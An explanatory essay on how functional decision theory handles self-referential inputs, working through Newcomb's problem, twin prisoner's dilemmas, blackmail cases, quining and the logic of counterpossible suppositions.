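# Self-referential inputs in functional decision theory and in agents that model themselves

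## When is an agent's input about the agent itself?

An input to an agent is self-referential when it carries information about the decision the agent is about to make. For example, a robot may read its own program, a forecaster may tell a gambler which card the gambler will pick, or a program that plans for a network of computers may find another copy of itself running on one of them. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among its options, has trouble with such inputs. Most formal theories have the agent work out what would happen under each option, which is harder when the agent has information about which option it will take.

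Such inputs are central to functional decision theory's account of rational choice. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that an agent treat its choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would turn out best. This function, called the agent's decision function, maps inputs to actions. The behavior of other things in the world may also depend on it, because anyone who wants to predict the agent well has to work out what the function returns.

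### Choosing by hypotheticals

The agents in this literature maximize expected utility. Such an agent keeps a world model, which represents how things are and how they depend on one another. For each available action it makes a modified copy of the world model in which it takes that action. Yudkowsky and Soares call the copy the agent's hypothetical for the action. The agent scores each hypothetical and takes the action with the highest score:

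EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) · U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P(a ↪ o) is its probability in the hypothetical for action a. The agent uses hypotheticals to compare its options and then discards them, rather than holding them as beliefs.

Almost all of the disagreement is about the hooked arrow. Rival theories accept the same sum but construct the hypotheticals differently, and two problems illustrate the difference.

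Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophers in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. She has since left, and the agent may now take both boxes or box B alone.

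In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two agents in separate rooms must each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They reason in exactly the same way, and both know it. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. An agent who defects against a cooperator gets $1,001,000 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem with the twin's choice in the role of box B, because defecting always adds $1,000 and the $1,000,000 depends on what the twin does.

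Evidential decision theory builds a hypothetical by conditioning on the action, so it includes whatever the agent would believe on learning that it had taken that action. Causal decision theory changes the physical act and its effects, and holds everything else fixed. Functional decision theory changes the output of the decision function and everything that depends on it, including an accurate prediction and a twin's choice. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defecting against a twin in the prisoner's dilemma, because it treats the other party's move as already settled. The other two theories recommend taking only box B and cooperating.

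Philosophers disagree about whether to take one box or both. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, cite a 2009 survey in which 31.4% of respondents favored taking both boxes and 21.3% favored taking one. They also argue that the problem is less exotic than it looks, since employers predict whether employees will prove trustworthy, and someone who predicts an AI system may have its source code. The predictor doesn't have to be very accurate either. With the sums above, an agent that treats the contents of box B as linked to its own choice has a higher expected payoff from taking only box B once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

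### Agents outside the world and agents inside it

Neither problem can arise for an agent that stands outside its environment and leaves no trace of itself there. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this with Alexei, who plays a video game by watching the screen and pressing buttons. He can treat the game as a function from button presses to pixels and look for the presses that score highest, without ever having to think about himself.

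Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic. The standard formal example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized learning agent, which weighs every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable, so no environment it considers could contain it. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) repeat the comparison with a video game and add that the player does not suppose the game is simulating him. Dualism accurately describes a program that plays chess or Go, but not a robot that must maintain its own hardware.

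An embedded agent is part of the environment it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant's example is Emmy, who is smaller than her world and made of the same material. She has only an environment, without a function from actions to outcomes, and her decision is one of the facts about that environment. A large enough environment may also contain a copy of her.

Everitt and his coauthors put the contrast in a formula. Let s be a hidden state of the world, such as whether box B is full, let a be the agent's action and let e be what the agent then observes. A dualistic agent starts with a probability distribution over e for each action, and needs nothing more. An embedded agent starts with a single distribution over everything:

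P(s, a, e) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a)

The middle factor, P(a | s), is the agent's model of itself. It gives the probability that the agent will take action a if the hidden state is s. It also makes the action informative about s. Evidential decision theory uses that information and weights the hidden states by P(s | a), while causal decision theory leaves it out and weights them by P(s).

Most work on learning agents still leaves this factor out. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) call the agents in standard reinforcement learning theory "decoupled", meaning that they form beliefs about an environment that does not include them. The paper proposes agents that predict their own actions together with their observations. Such an agent can learn about others by learning about itself, because two AI systems may share a base model or have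 separately arrived at the same solution to a task.

### Supposing what will not happen

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) observe in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that if an embedded agent and its environment are both deterministic, the agent will take exactly one action. All but one of its hypotheticals then describe something that never happens.

A driver can sensibly ask how long the trip would have taken by the other road. The supposition is false, but it does not contradict itself. A hypothetical can become contradictory when it also contains the agent's program. Jessica Taylor gives an example in *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*. A robot learns that its source code is "A". It believes it could take action X or action Y, and it takes X. Later it runs "A" on the observations it had at the time, and "A" returns X. The robot then asks what would have happened if it had taken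 Y. In that world, "A" would have to return Y on those same observations. But logic determines what a fixed program returns on a fixed input, just as it determines the sum of 6288 and 1048, so that world could not exist. Philosophers call a question about such a world a counterpossible.

So whether the supposition is false or impossible depends on what else the agent keeps in the hypothetical. A robot that has never seen its program can suppose that it takes Y without contradicting anything it knows. Once it has read the program, the supposition is impossible, but the robot can't tell until it works out what the program returns.

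Taylor prefers to let the program vary. If the robot had taken Y, its source code would have been something else, say "B", and it would never have read "A". This removes the contradiction, but a commenter on the essay objects that the most plausible world in which the robot has a different program may differ from the real one in many other ways, and that how good or bad that world is has little to do with the choice at hand.

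This philosophical difficulty also breaks the calculations. The probability of an outcome given an action is a ratio, and for an action that the agent is certain not to take, the ratio is zero over zero. Everitt and his coauthors avoid this by requiring the self-model to give every action some positive probability. They concede that the self-model then doesn't match the agent, whose policy is deterministic. Agents that reason by proof also run into trouble, because a false statement implies every statement, which can lead such an agent to take a five-dollar bill over a ten.

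A little real randomness can give the ratio a value, but it may be the wrong one. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two actions, and takes the better one only if a cosmic ray hits its circuits. Conditional on the better action, the agent has damaged hardware and should pay to have itself reset, so the ratio gives the value of having been hit by a cosmic ray.

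### Descriptions, predictions and copies

Self-referential content is any part of an agent's input or world model that describes the agent's decision function, the output of that function, or a copy or prediction of the agent. There are three kinds, and some cause more trouble than others.

The mildest kind of self-referential input is a description of the agent, such as the robot's source code. A name alone also counts, such as the variable in a functional decision theorist's world model that stands for the output of its own decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this self-reference harmless, on the grounds that an agent can have a name for a value without knowing the value.

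A prediction or a proof supplies the value, as when the predictor tells the agent what she foresaw or the agent proves that its program returns X. The agent's own probability that it will do X belongs here too. An input can also reveal a prediction without stating it. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills box B if and only if she expects the agent to leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. An agent that sees a million dollars in box B can therefore infer her prediction. A commenter on Chris Leong's post *Clarifying Logical Counterfactuals* describes a perfect predictor that cooks only meals it predicts its guest will eat, so a pudding on the table implies that the guest will eat it.

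A copy is anything in the world that does what the agent does, such as the twin in the other room, the predictor's mental model of the agent, or a simulation on a server. The agent's own body also counts as a copy when the world model describes it as hardware. Copies are hard to find. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent would recognize its own algorithm if it were written in a foreign programming language or deliberately obscured. Recognizing it in a description of transistors or molecules is harder still, because no transistor is labeled as the decision. Even the machine's physical boundary can be unclear. They describe an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell in which an evolutionary algorithm, searching for a circuit that oscillates, used the tracks of its own motherboard as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

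Something can correlate with an agent's choice without being a copy of the agent. Everitt and his coauthors describe a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats, so that stroking a kitten is evidence of infection. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it decisive that the parasite does not compute the agent's decision, so a functional decision theorist strokes the kitten for the same reason that she would smoke if a lesion caused both a love of smoking and cancer. The distinction between a correlate and a copy is not perfectly sharp, though, because an agent that learned it was infected would learn something about what it was likely to do.

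An agent can also easily derive one kind of content from another. If it has a description of its decision function and enough time, it can run the function to get a prediction. If it has a copy of itself, it can watch what the copy does. An agent that throws away the predictor's note but keeps its own source code may therefore be no better off.

### Blocking, deleting and replacing

An editing step is an operation on self-referential content that takes place before the agent compares its options. There are three such operations.

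Blocking leaves the content in place but prevents the agent from deriving its own action from that content. Demski and Garrabrant mention a simple rule that does this, under which an agent that is too sure of its action takes a different one. If an agent with this rule proved that it would take action X, it would take another action, and the proof's conclusion would be false. An agent whose reasoning is sound therefore can't find such a proof, though it can still read every line of its own program.

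Leong proposes erasing enough of the agent's knowledge that several options are consistent with what remains. Because one kind of content is easy to infer from another, the erasure has to cover everything from which the agent could work out which option it will take. Leong does not claim to have a general criterion for what to erase.

Replacing takes out the content and puts a free variable in its place. The best-known example is the intervention, written do(a), which causal decision theory borrows from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs. An intervention sets the action to a chosen value and ignores whatever would normally have produced it. In the formula above, the self-model drops out:

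P(s, e | do(a)) = P(s) · P(e | s, a)

Nothing now predicts the action, but the last factor still describes its consequences. Deletion alone does not guarantee this. Demski and Garrabrant describe a universe with a hole in it for the agent, and say that cutting the hole is most of the work.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs a copy of the agent's program. The world model contains the program, the fact that it returns "one box", and the fact that the predictor therefore filled box B. To block, the agent keeps the program but makes sure that it cannot prove what the program returns. To delete, it removes "one box" and should also remove the fact that box B is full, which would reveal the output. To replace, it substitutes a variable x for "one box" and tries each value of x in turn. Causal decision theory and functional decision theory both replace, but causal decision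 theory substitutes x only for the agent's own physical action, while functional decision theory also substitutes it for the output of the predictor's copy.

The agent need not do the editing itself. An engine is a component, separate from the part that chooses, that works out what would follow from each option. It may be a prover, a predictor or a planner. Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure in which a prover receives a description of the environment and a description of the agent's algorithm. The prover goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, searching for a proof that some policy, meaning a rule from observations to actions, would bring each one about. The choosing part just returns the first policy for which the search succeeds. The prover does not need to be given the agent's location in the environment, because finding a proof includes finding that location. Soares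 and Fallenstein also consider the case in which the agent's algorithm is this same procedure, so the description of the algorithm also describes the prover.

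## How does functional decision theory refer to its own output without going in a circle?

Under functional decision theory, an agent should choose the best output for its own decision function. To compare outputs, it needs a world model that includes that output, because the behavior of a predictor or a twin may depend on it. But the world model is also an input to the decision function, so the agent needs the model to compute the output. If it also had to know the output before it could build the model, it would never finish deciding.

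Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the circle by having the agent refer to its output before it knows what that output is. Comparing their rule for functional decision theory with their rule for causal decision theory, which does not mention the decision function, helps show how this works.

### The two rules

The causal rule is equation 3 in their paper:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

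The agent's world model consists of P, a probability distribution over a set of variables, and G, a graph of the same variables with an arrow from one to another wherever the first directly affects the second. x is what the agent has observed. On the right-hand side, ACT is the variable for the agent's physical action, a is one of the available actions, and OBS is the variable for the agent's observations. V is the utility of the outcome, and E(V | ...) is the expected value of V given whatever follows the bar. argmaxₐ means that the agent returns the action a with the highest expected value.

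Causal decision theory borrows its intervention, the do operator, from Pearl. To apply do(ACT = one box), the agent sets ACT to "one box", follows the arrows that lead out of ACT, and recomputes every variable it reaches. All other variables keep their old probabilities.

Yudkowsky and Soares call an agent who follows this rule Carl. In Carl's graph for Newcomb's problem, his predisposition affects both his act and the prediction, and the prediction determines whether box B is full. The only arrow out of ACT leads to the outcome, so box B stays the same when Carl recomputes the graph for a different act. If he thinks box B is full with probability p, he uses the same p in both hypotheticals, so taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead whatever p is.

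The functional rule is equation 4:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) = a))

Most of the symbols mean what they meant before, but P now also includes variables for the values of mathematical functions, such as the sum of two numbers. G now includes arrows for logical and mathematical dependence as well as causal dependence, so an arrow can run from the value of a function to the display of a calculator that computes it.

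The expression FDT(P, G, x) occurs twice in equation 4, with different meanings. On the left, it is the action the agent takes. Inside the do operator, it is the name of a variable in the agent's model, and the underlines mark the difference. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the notation with an example in which x is 3, so Z followed by an underlined x is the variable name Z3. FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) is likewise the name formed by writing out P, G and x in full. That variable stands for the output of functional decision theory on P, G and x, the same inputs on which the agent is now running it.

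In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares give a parallel equation and sum it up as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." The theory still recommends an action, but the agent finds it by supposing that its deliberation reaches different conclusions, not that its body moves in different ways.

### A name without a value

Yudkowsky and Soares call this self-reference harmless. Topper (2020) explains in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* that the output is a variable in the model because the agent does not yet know what its output will be. Similarly, a novelist can write "the last word of this book" in chapter one before choosing that word.

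The agent sets the variable to "one box" and calculates the expected utility, does the same for "two boxes", and returns the action with the higher expected utility. Only this last step determines the output, and the agent doesn't need to know the output to carry out the earlier steps.

The agent would go in a circle if it tried to find the variable's value by running its own decision function on P, G and x, because that run would reach the same step and start another run, and so on forever. The do operator avoids this because setting a variable to a value does not require knowing its actual value. It also overwrites whatever probability P gave to each output beforehand, whereas an evidential agent's choice can depend on how likely it thought each of its acts was.

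The variable's name contains P and G written out in full, but the variable is itself part of both. So it seems that P must contain a complete copy of itself plus more, which no finite text can do.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer this by citing a result that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938, his second recursion theorem. Take any program that receives the text of a program as one of its inputs. According to the theorem, there is another program that does the same job using its own text as that input. The technique for writing such programs goes by the name of quining. Here is a short example in the programming language Python:

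```
s = 's = %r\nme = s %% s\nname = "output of: " + me\nprint("one box")'
me = s % s
name = "output of: " + me
print("one box")
```

The first line stores a template of the whole program, with a gap, marked %r, where the template's own text belongs. (In the template, \n stands for a line break and %% for a single percent sign.) The second line fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template. The result, stored under the label "me", is the exact text of all four lines. The program doesn't need to contain a full copy of itself because it uses the template twice, once as the frame and once as the text that fills the gap.

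The third line then builds a name for the program's output, before the fourth line produces any output. In a functional decision theorist, the fourth line would instead compare hypotheticals, and the name would identify the variable to intervene on.

Kleene's theorem answers the circularity objection, but it shows only that an agent can describe itself. An agent that has its own source code may also be able to work out what that code returns, and the theorem doesn't prevent it from trying.

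### Newcomb's problem in numbers

Yudkowsky and Soares call their functional decision theorist Fiona. Her graph for Newcomb's problem looks like Carl's, except that a variable for her decision function's output replaces the one for his predisposition. Arrows run from this variable to her act and to the prediction. A separate variable represents whether the prediction is correct, which has probability 0.99.

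Fiona first sets her output to "one box". Her act changes to match, and so does the prediction, unless the predictor errs. Box B is therefore full with probability 0.99:

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

She then sets her output to "two boxes". Box B is now full only if the predictor errs:

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The first number is higher, so Fiona takes box B alone.

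Eve, who follows evidential decision theory, gets the same two numbers by conditioning on each act. Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly give her value for one-boxing as $999,000, though the error doesn't change her decision to take one box. The probability of a full box in her first hypothetical is 0.99, so the correct value is $990,000, which Topper also calculates.

Fiona differs from Carl here only because her intervention also changes the prediction. Topper points out that if the agent's act is the only thing that depends on its decision function, functional and causal decision theory give the same answer. His example is a prisoner's dilemma against a causal decision theorist. The opponent runs a different function, so the functional decision theorist holds the opponent's move fixed and defects.

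Fiona knows how she reasons, so she is almost certain that she will take one box, and therefore about 99% certain that box B is full. Some readers will suspect that she is making a mistake by not taking both boxes and collecting the extra $1,000.

This objection uses Carl's calculation with p, the chance of a full box, set to 0.99. The calculation changes Fiona's act but holds the prediction fixed. Taking both boxes is then worth 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000, which beats the $990,000 for taking one.

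Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Fiona weighs her options differently. Because her decision function returns "one box", she believes that box B is probably full. To find out what would happen if she took both boxes, she supposes that the function returns something else, in which case the prediction changes too and box B is probably empty. She never imagines her act changing while the function's output stays the same, and she needn't believe that her choice sends a signal back in time.

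The reply shows that Fiona's reasoning is stable, in that being sure of her choice gives her no reason to change it. But the reply won't persuade Carl, who thinks one should hold the prediction fixed.

### What the agent does with an observation

Equation 3 contains the term OBS = x, and equation 4 does not. Carl responds to an observation by conditioning on it, so he discards every possibility in which he sees something else. Fiona uses the observation to choose which output variable to intervene on. Her decision function may return one action when she sees a full box and another when she sees an empty one, so her model has a separate output variable for each case.

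The difference shows in the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where the predictor predicts what the agent will do on seeing both boxes full. If both are full, Carl and Eve condition on this, calculate that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking only box B yields $1,000,000, and take both. A good predictor foresees this, so they rarely see box B full.

Fiona sees the same full boxes and sets the variable for her output on seeing a full box. Let q be the probability that she would take both boxes on seeing box B empty. If she sets her output to "one box", then with probability 0.99 the predictor fills the box and Fiona gets $1,000,000. With probability 0.01 the predictor errs, Fiona faces an empty box, and she gets $1,000 if she takes both:

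0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q

If she sets her output to "two boxes", the box is full only when the predictor errs:

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

The first total is far higher for every q from 0 to 1, so Fiona leaves the $1,000 behind, even though she can see the million. When she imagines taking both boxes, she also imagines that the box holding the million would probably have been empty.

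Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the second total, and their formula for this step also includes the term OBS = full, which they correctly leave out of the calculation. The extra term matters more than the misprint because if Fiona conditioned on a full box after setting her output, she would get $1,001,000 for two boxes and $1,000,000 for one, so she would take both boxes, as Carl does.

The calculation above leaves q unspecified because Fiona is choosing only what to do on seeing a full box. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of the theory in which the agent chooses a whole policy, though they think the difference matters only in some problems with several agents. The transparent-box problem has four policies. Taking one box if B is full and both if it is empty is worth $990,010. Always taking one box is worth $990,000, always taking both is worth $11,000, and taking both only if B is full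 is worth $10,010.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, base their definition of functional decision theory on this version. Their agent intervenes on its decision rule, the variable that determines what it does after each observation, and does not condition on what it has observed, a feature they call updatelessness. They argue that updatelessness explains one-boxing in the transparent Newcomb problem without logical dependence, since an updateless version of causal decision theory would also take one box. Logical dependence matters in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where changing one agent's rule has no physical effect on the other's.

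Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a case of blackmail in which it seems wise to ignore what one can plainly see. Eve hears a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and drafts a letter asking her for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if the house is sound and Eve will pay, or the house has termites and Eve will refuse. Eve receives the letter and pays, because given the letter, paying means that there are no termites.

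In a conversation on the website of MIRI, the institute where he and Yudkowsky developed the theory, Soares works through the alternative. Let t be the probability of termites. If the woman's decision function returns "pay", she loses $1,000,000 when there are termites, in which case no letter comes, and $1,000 when there are none. If it returns "refuse", she loses $1,000,000 when there are termites and nothing otherwise. Refusing is better by $1,000 × (1 − t). (The sum in *Cheating Death in Damascus* puts the gap at a flat $1,000, because it charges the woman for paying even when no letter comes. The verdict is the same.)

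Soares's correspondent objects that a person who has already received the letter should do whatever is best given that fact. Soares answers that paying would waste $1,000, because it has no effect on the termites. That is a good answer here, and Carl agrees with it. But it doesn't apply to the transparent boxes, where taking box A adds $1,000 to what the agent can see in front of her.

The cost is much larger in another blackmail case. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 to the victim, unless the victim pays $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Fiona refuses, because agents who refuse are rarely blackmailed. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment with probability 0.0009, refusing costs Fiona $900 on average, and paying costs her $1,000. (The two costs are equal at an error rate of 0.1%, so the 0.011% at which Yudkowsky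 and Soares have her start paying should presumably be 0.11%.) Yudkowsky and Soares accept that Fiona will refuse even when she has the letter in her hand and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake, and that she will then lose $1,000,000 to save $1,000.

The defense of Fiona's way of choosing is that it does better on average over all the situations she might face. This won't satisfy someone who thinks a choice should be best for the person making it now. The disagreement is about whether to judge the choice before or after the observation, and the equations don't determine which is right.

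### Where the graph comes from

Fiona's calculations were easy because she already had a graph with the right arrows in it. Yudkowsky and Soares first consider a rule that does without the graph:

FDT\*(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | true(FDT(P̲, x̲) = a))

The `true` operator takes a logical or mathematical sentence and revises P to describe how things would be if the sentence were true. One could use it to ask how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. (Both are unproved claims about prime numbers.) An agent could use it to ask how much utility to expect if its decision function returned "two boxes".

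Nobody knows how to define this operator. If the twin prime conjecture is true, supposing it false contradicts arithmetic, and there is no accepted rule for which other mathematical facts should change along with it. The agent's own output raises the same difficulty, since every output but one is logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no formal definition of conditional probability that covers false logical sentences, so ordinary conditional probability doesn't help either.

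Functional decision theory therefore requires that the agent receive the graph G as an input. G already records which variables depend on the agent's output, so the agent can use Pearl's `do` operator instead of a `true` operator. This is a good way to state the theory, but the hardest part of the problem is then constructing G.

Causal decision theory also takes its graph as given, but Pearl has explained how to work out causal structure from observation and experiment. In the experiment MacDermott and colleagues describe for agents, researchers would find similar agents in the same situation, assign them actions at random in a way no predictor could have foreseen, and record how they fare. No one can run the corresponding experiment on a decision function, because a fixed function on a fixed input can't return a random value. Yudkowsky and Soares call inferring these dependencies perhaps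 the largest open problem for their theory, and Topper says there is still no method for detecting them from raw data.

The missing method matters a great deal. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares imagine that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and that the predictor looks only at eye color. A blue-eyed functional decision theorist who knows this takes both boxes, since her eye color does not depend on her decision function. Yet this predictor could have as good a record as the one in the original problem, so an agent that knew only the record would not know which graph to use.

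Real predictors would probably fall somewhere in between. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that one could build a fairly accurate predictor today from statistical patterns in people's choices, and that a person who faces it should take both boxes. He thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating the person's thoughts, in which case she could not tell whether she was the simulation, and even causal decision theory would favor taking one box. A simulation of Fiona's thoughts clearly depends on her decision function. It is less clear whether a prediction based on her age and grades, which may be related to how she reasons, also depends on it. Equation 4 does not determine a choice until someone decides whether to draw the arrow.

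Logic does at least rule out some graphs. Levinstein and Soares discuss an assassin who must decide whether to shoot a despot. Some people have a brain lesion that makes them both more inclined to shoot and certain to miss. If the assassin follows functional decision theory, the graph can't have an arrow from the lesion to the decision, because the theory's output on given inputs is a mathematical fact that no lesion can change.

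The lesion must therefore affect the act in some other way, which the story doesn't specify. In Levinstein and Soares's version, the lesion affects which of two hard-wired programs the assassin has, and each program overrides functional decision theory with probability y. The theory then recommends shooting, for a gain of (1 − y) × (0.2 × −30 + 0.8 × 10) = 2 − 2y. Levinstein and Soares concede that other versions of the story are different problems with different answers.

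An agent that is unsure which graph is correct can assign a probability to each candidate. Levinstein and Soares give a general equation in which the agent computes the expected utility of an output in each graph and weights the results by the graphs' probabilities. Suppose Fiona gives probability r to the graph in which the prediction depends on her decision function, and 1 − r to one in which it does not. One-boxing is better by $979,000 in the first graph and worse by $1,000 in the second, so she should take one box whenever r is above about 0.1%.

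So at Newcomb's stakes, Fiona can be very unsure about the arrow without it changing her choice. If the prize in box B were smaller, that uncertainty could change her choice, and she would need a principled way to arrive at r.

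## What else changes if the decision function had given another output?

Anyone who draws the graph for functional decision theory has to decide which other facts would be different if the decision function had returned another output. This is easy to decide for a driver who might have taken another road. She would have arrived at a different time, but her car would still be blue. It is harder for a fixed function, because the function can't return any other output.

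Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate subjunctive dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which both add 6288 and 1048 and display 7336. Neither machine affects the other, but anyone who sees one display can be fairly sure of the other. The displays "subjunctively depend" on the same function, meaning that both machines compute it. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies what a calculator in Paris displays would write something else if it displayed something else. A coincidental match doesn't count. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the one in Tokyo.

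In Newcomb's problem, the agent and the predictor's model of her are like the two calculators. When the agent supposes that her function returns "two boxes", she should change everything that subjunctively depends on that output, including the prediction, and nothing else. Applying the same rule to the calculators means supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, and it is unclear what that would involve.

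### Five ways for a sum to be wrong

The essay *Contaminated Worlds Theory* lists five incompatible ways to suppose that 6288 + 1048 ≠ 7336:

- All the symbols keep their usual meanings. Subtracting 1048 from both sides gives 6288 ≠ 6288, and subtracting 6288 gives 0 ≠ 0. Adding any number to both sides then shows that this number is not equal to itself.
- Addition has one exception, for 6288 and 1048. Since 1 + 6288 + 1047 is still 7336, the result of a sum now depends on how one groups the numbers.
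- The plus sign stands for another operation, such as subtraction. Then 6288 + 1048 is 5240, and 6288 + (−1048) is 7336.
- The numeral 1048 stands for some other number. Anyone who combines the original two quantities of coins still has as many coins as before, but numerals no longer follow the place-value system.
- Numerals to the left of the equals sign are in base 10, and numerals to the right are in base 16. The sum is the same number as ever, but the right-hand side should read 1CA8.

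Supposing that a decision function returns "two boxes" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that the function has an exception for this one input, or that it follows a different procedure throughout. It could also mean that the name "functional decision theory" refers to some other function, or that the function is unchanged but the laws of logic are different.

The agent's choice can depend on which of these alternatives she considers. Suppose the predictor tested a model of the agent on a version of Newcomb's problem with blue boxes, and the agent now faces red ones. If the function has an exception for red boxes only, the prediction stays the same, and she gains $1,000 by taking both boxes. If the function follows a different procedure for boxes of any color, the prediction changes too, and she should take one.

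The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises this problem for whole decisions in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), where he criticizes the Yudkowsky and Soares paper he had refereed for a journal. Suppose the theory in fact recommends one act in problem P and another in problem P′. An agent who supposes a different recommendation for P needs to know whether she may hold the one for P′ fixed. If she may not, she will sometimes choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

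If the decision function had given another output, everyone who ever followed the theory when facing the same choice would also have acted differently. In Schwarz's example, a man is deciding whether to have a child, which he knows would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So the theory recommends having the child. Causal decision theorists in his position don't have this reason to have a child, and they live better lives.

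### Does anything follow from a false sum?

The best-known account of "what if" questions comes from David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker. Roughly, "if A were true, C would be true" holds when C is true in the possible worlds most like ours in which A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, and the sentence counts as true whatever C is. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, give the example of squaring the circle, which is impossible. On this account, it is true that if Hobbes had squared the circle, people would have been surprised, and also true that if he had, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured.

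Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, hold that every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is true, a position known as vacuism. A functional decision theorist can't accept this, because every output except the one her function returns is impossible. If every claim about what would follow from the other outputs is true, she has no way to compare them with the actual one.

Schwarz reaches the same conclusion from the way mathematicians reason. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. Whenever they can derive Q from P, they accept that Q would be true if P were, even if Q is absurd. But anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. So if supposition works this way, then if the theory recommended two-boxing, box B would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

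The decision function returns 1 for "one box" or 2 for "two boxes", and its actual output here is 1. An agent who supposes that the output is 2 can still compute that it is 1, so 1 = 2. Subtracting 1 from both sides gives 0 = 1, and multiplying by a million gives 0 = 1,000,000, which implies that an empty box contains a million dollars.

Schwarz's conclusion depends on the premise that the agent's suppositions work like a mathematician's. A defender of the theory can reject the premise, but then she needs an account of supposition on which some things follow from an impossibility and others don't.

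Philosophers have tried to account for such hypotheticals by adding impossible worlds. Huang and Wen arrange worlds in layers. In some, gold has atomic number 50, which they call metaphysically impossible, but classical logic still holds, so one can reason about gold in the usual way. In worlds further out, logic fails, and a sentence and its negation can both be true. If a hypothetical keeps the agent's whole program and the rules of arithmetic but changes the output, it belongs in this outer layer, where the logic places almost no constraints. In one model, box B would be empty if the function returned "two boxes", and in another it would be full. Impossible worlds therefore allow the hypotheticals that functional decision theory needs, but don't determine which ones are correct.

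*Contaminated Worlds Theory* more playfully suggests using the contradictions. If one can prove anything in a hypothetical where the function returns the wrong output, an agent could reject every hypothetical in which she can prove that 0 = 1. The remaining action would be the one the theory recommends. The essay presents this as speculative, since no one has formalized the theory, and failing to prove a hypothetical consistent does not show that it is inconsistent.

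A more basic problem is that the test would show what the function returns but give no reason for returning it. An agent whose function returned "two boxes" would find the contradiction in the hypothetical where she takes one box, and so reject the better option.

### Can the agent still calculate?

Schwarz also doubts that an agent can assign probabilities under an impossible supposition. When the agent supposes that her function returns "two boxes", she presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, because an agent who is unsure whether 0 = 1 can't calculate anything. But elementary arithmetic implies that the function doesn't return "two boxes", and whatever follows from a certainty must have probability 1. She would then be certain both that the function returns "two boxes" and that it doesn't, which the rules of probability forbid. Expected utility is an average weighted by probabilities,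 so without them the theory's central formula has no clear meaning.

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Alexander Kocurek argues that this problem is solvable. Kocurek is a causal decision theorist, but he accepts the theory's verdicts for the sake of argument and asks only whether it can have the hypotheticals it needs. He distinguishes what logical words mean to the agent from what they mean to the theorist who describes her. Suppose the agent entertains "A and not A". In her sense of "not", the sentence has probability 1. In the theorist's sense, "not A" is true exactly when A isn't, so "A and not A" has probability 0. The rules of probability have to hold only for the theorist's sense of the words, and they do.

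On this approach, an agent supposes something impossible by reinterpreting words, much as one might suppose that the numeral 1048 stands for another number. If she wants to know whether box B would be empty if her function returned "two boxes", she looks for interpretations and worlds that make "my function returns 'two boxes'" true and checks whether they also make "box B is empty" true.

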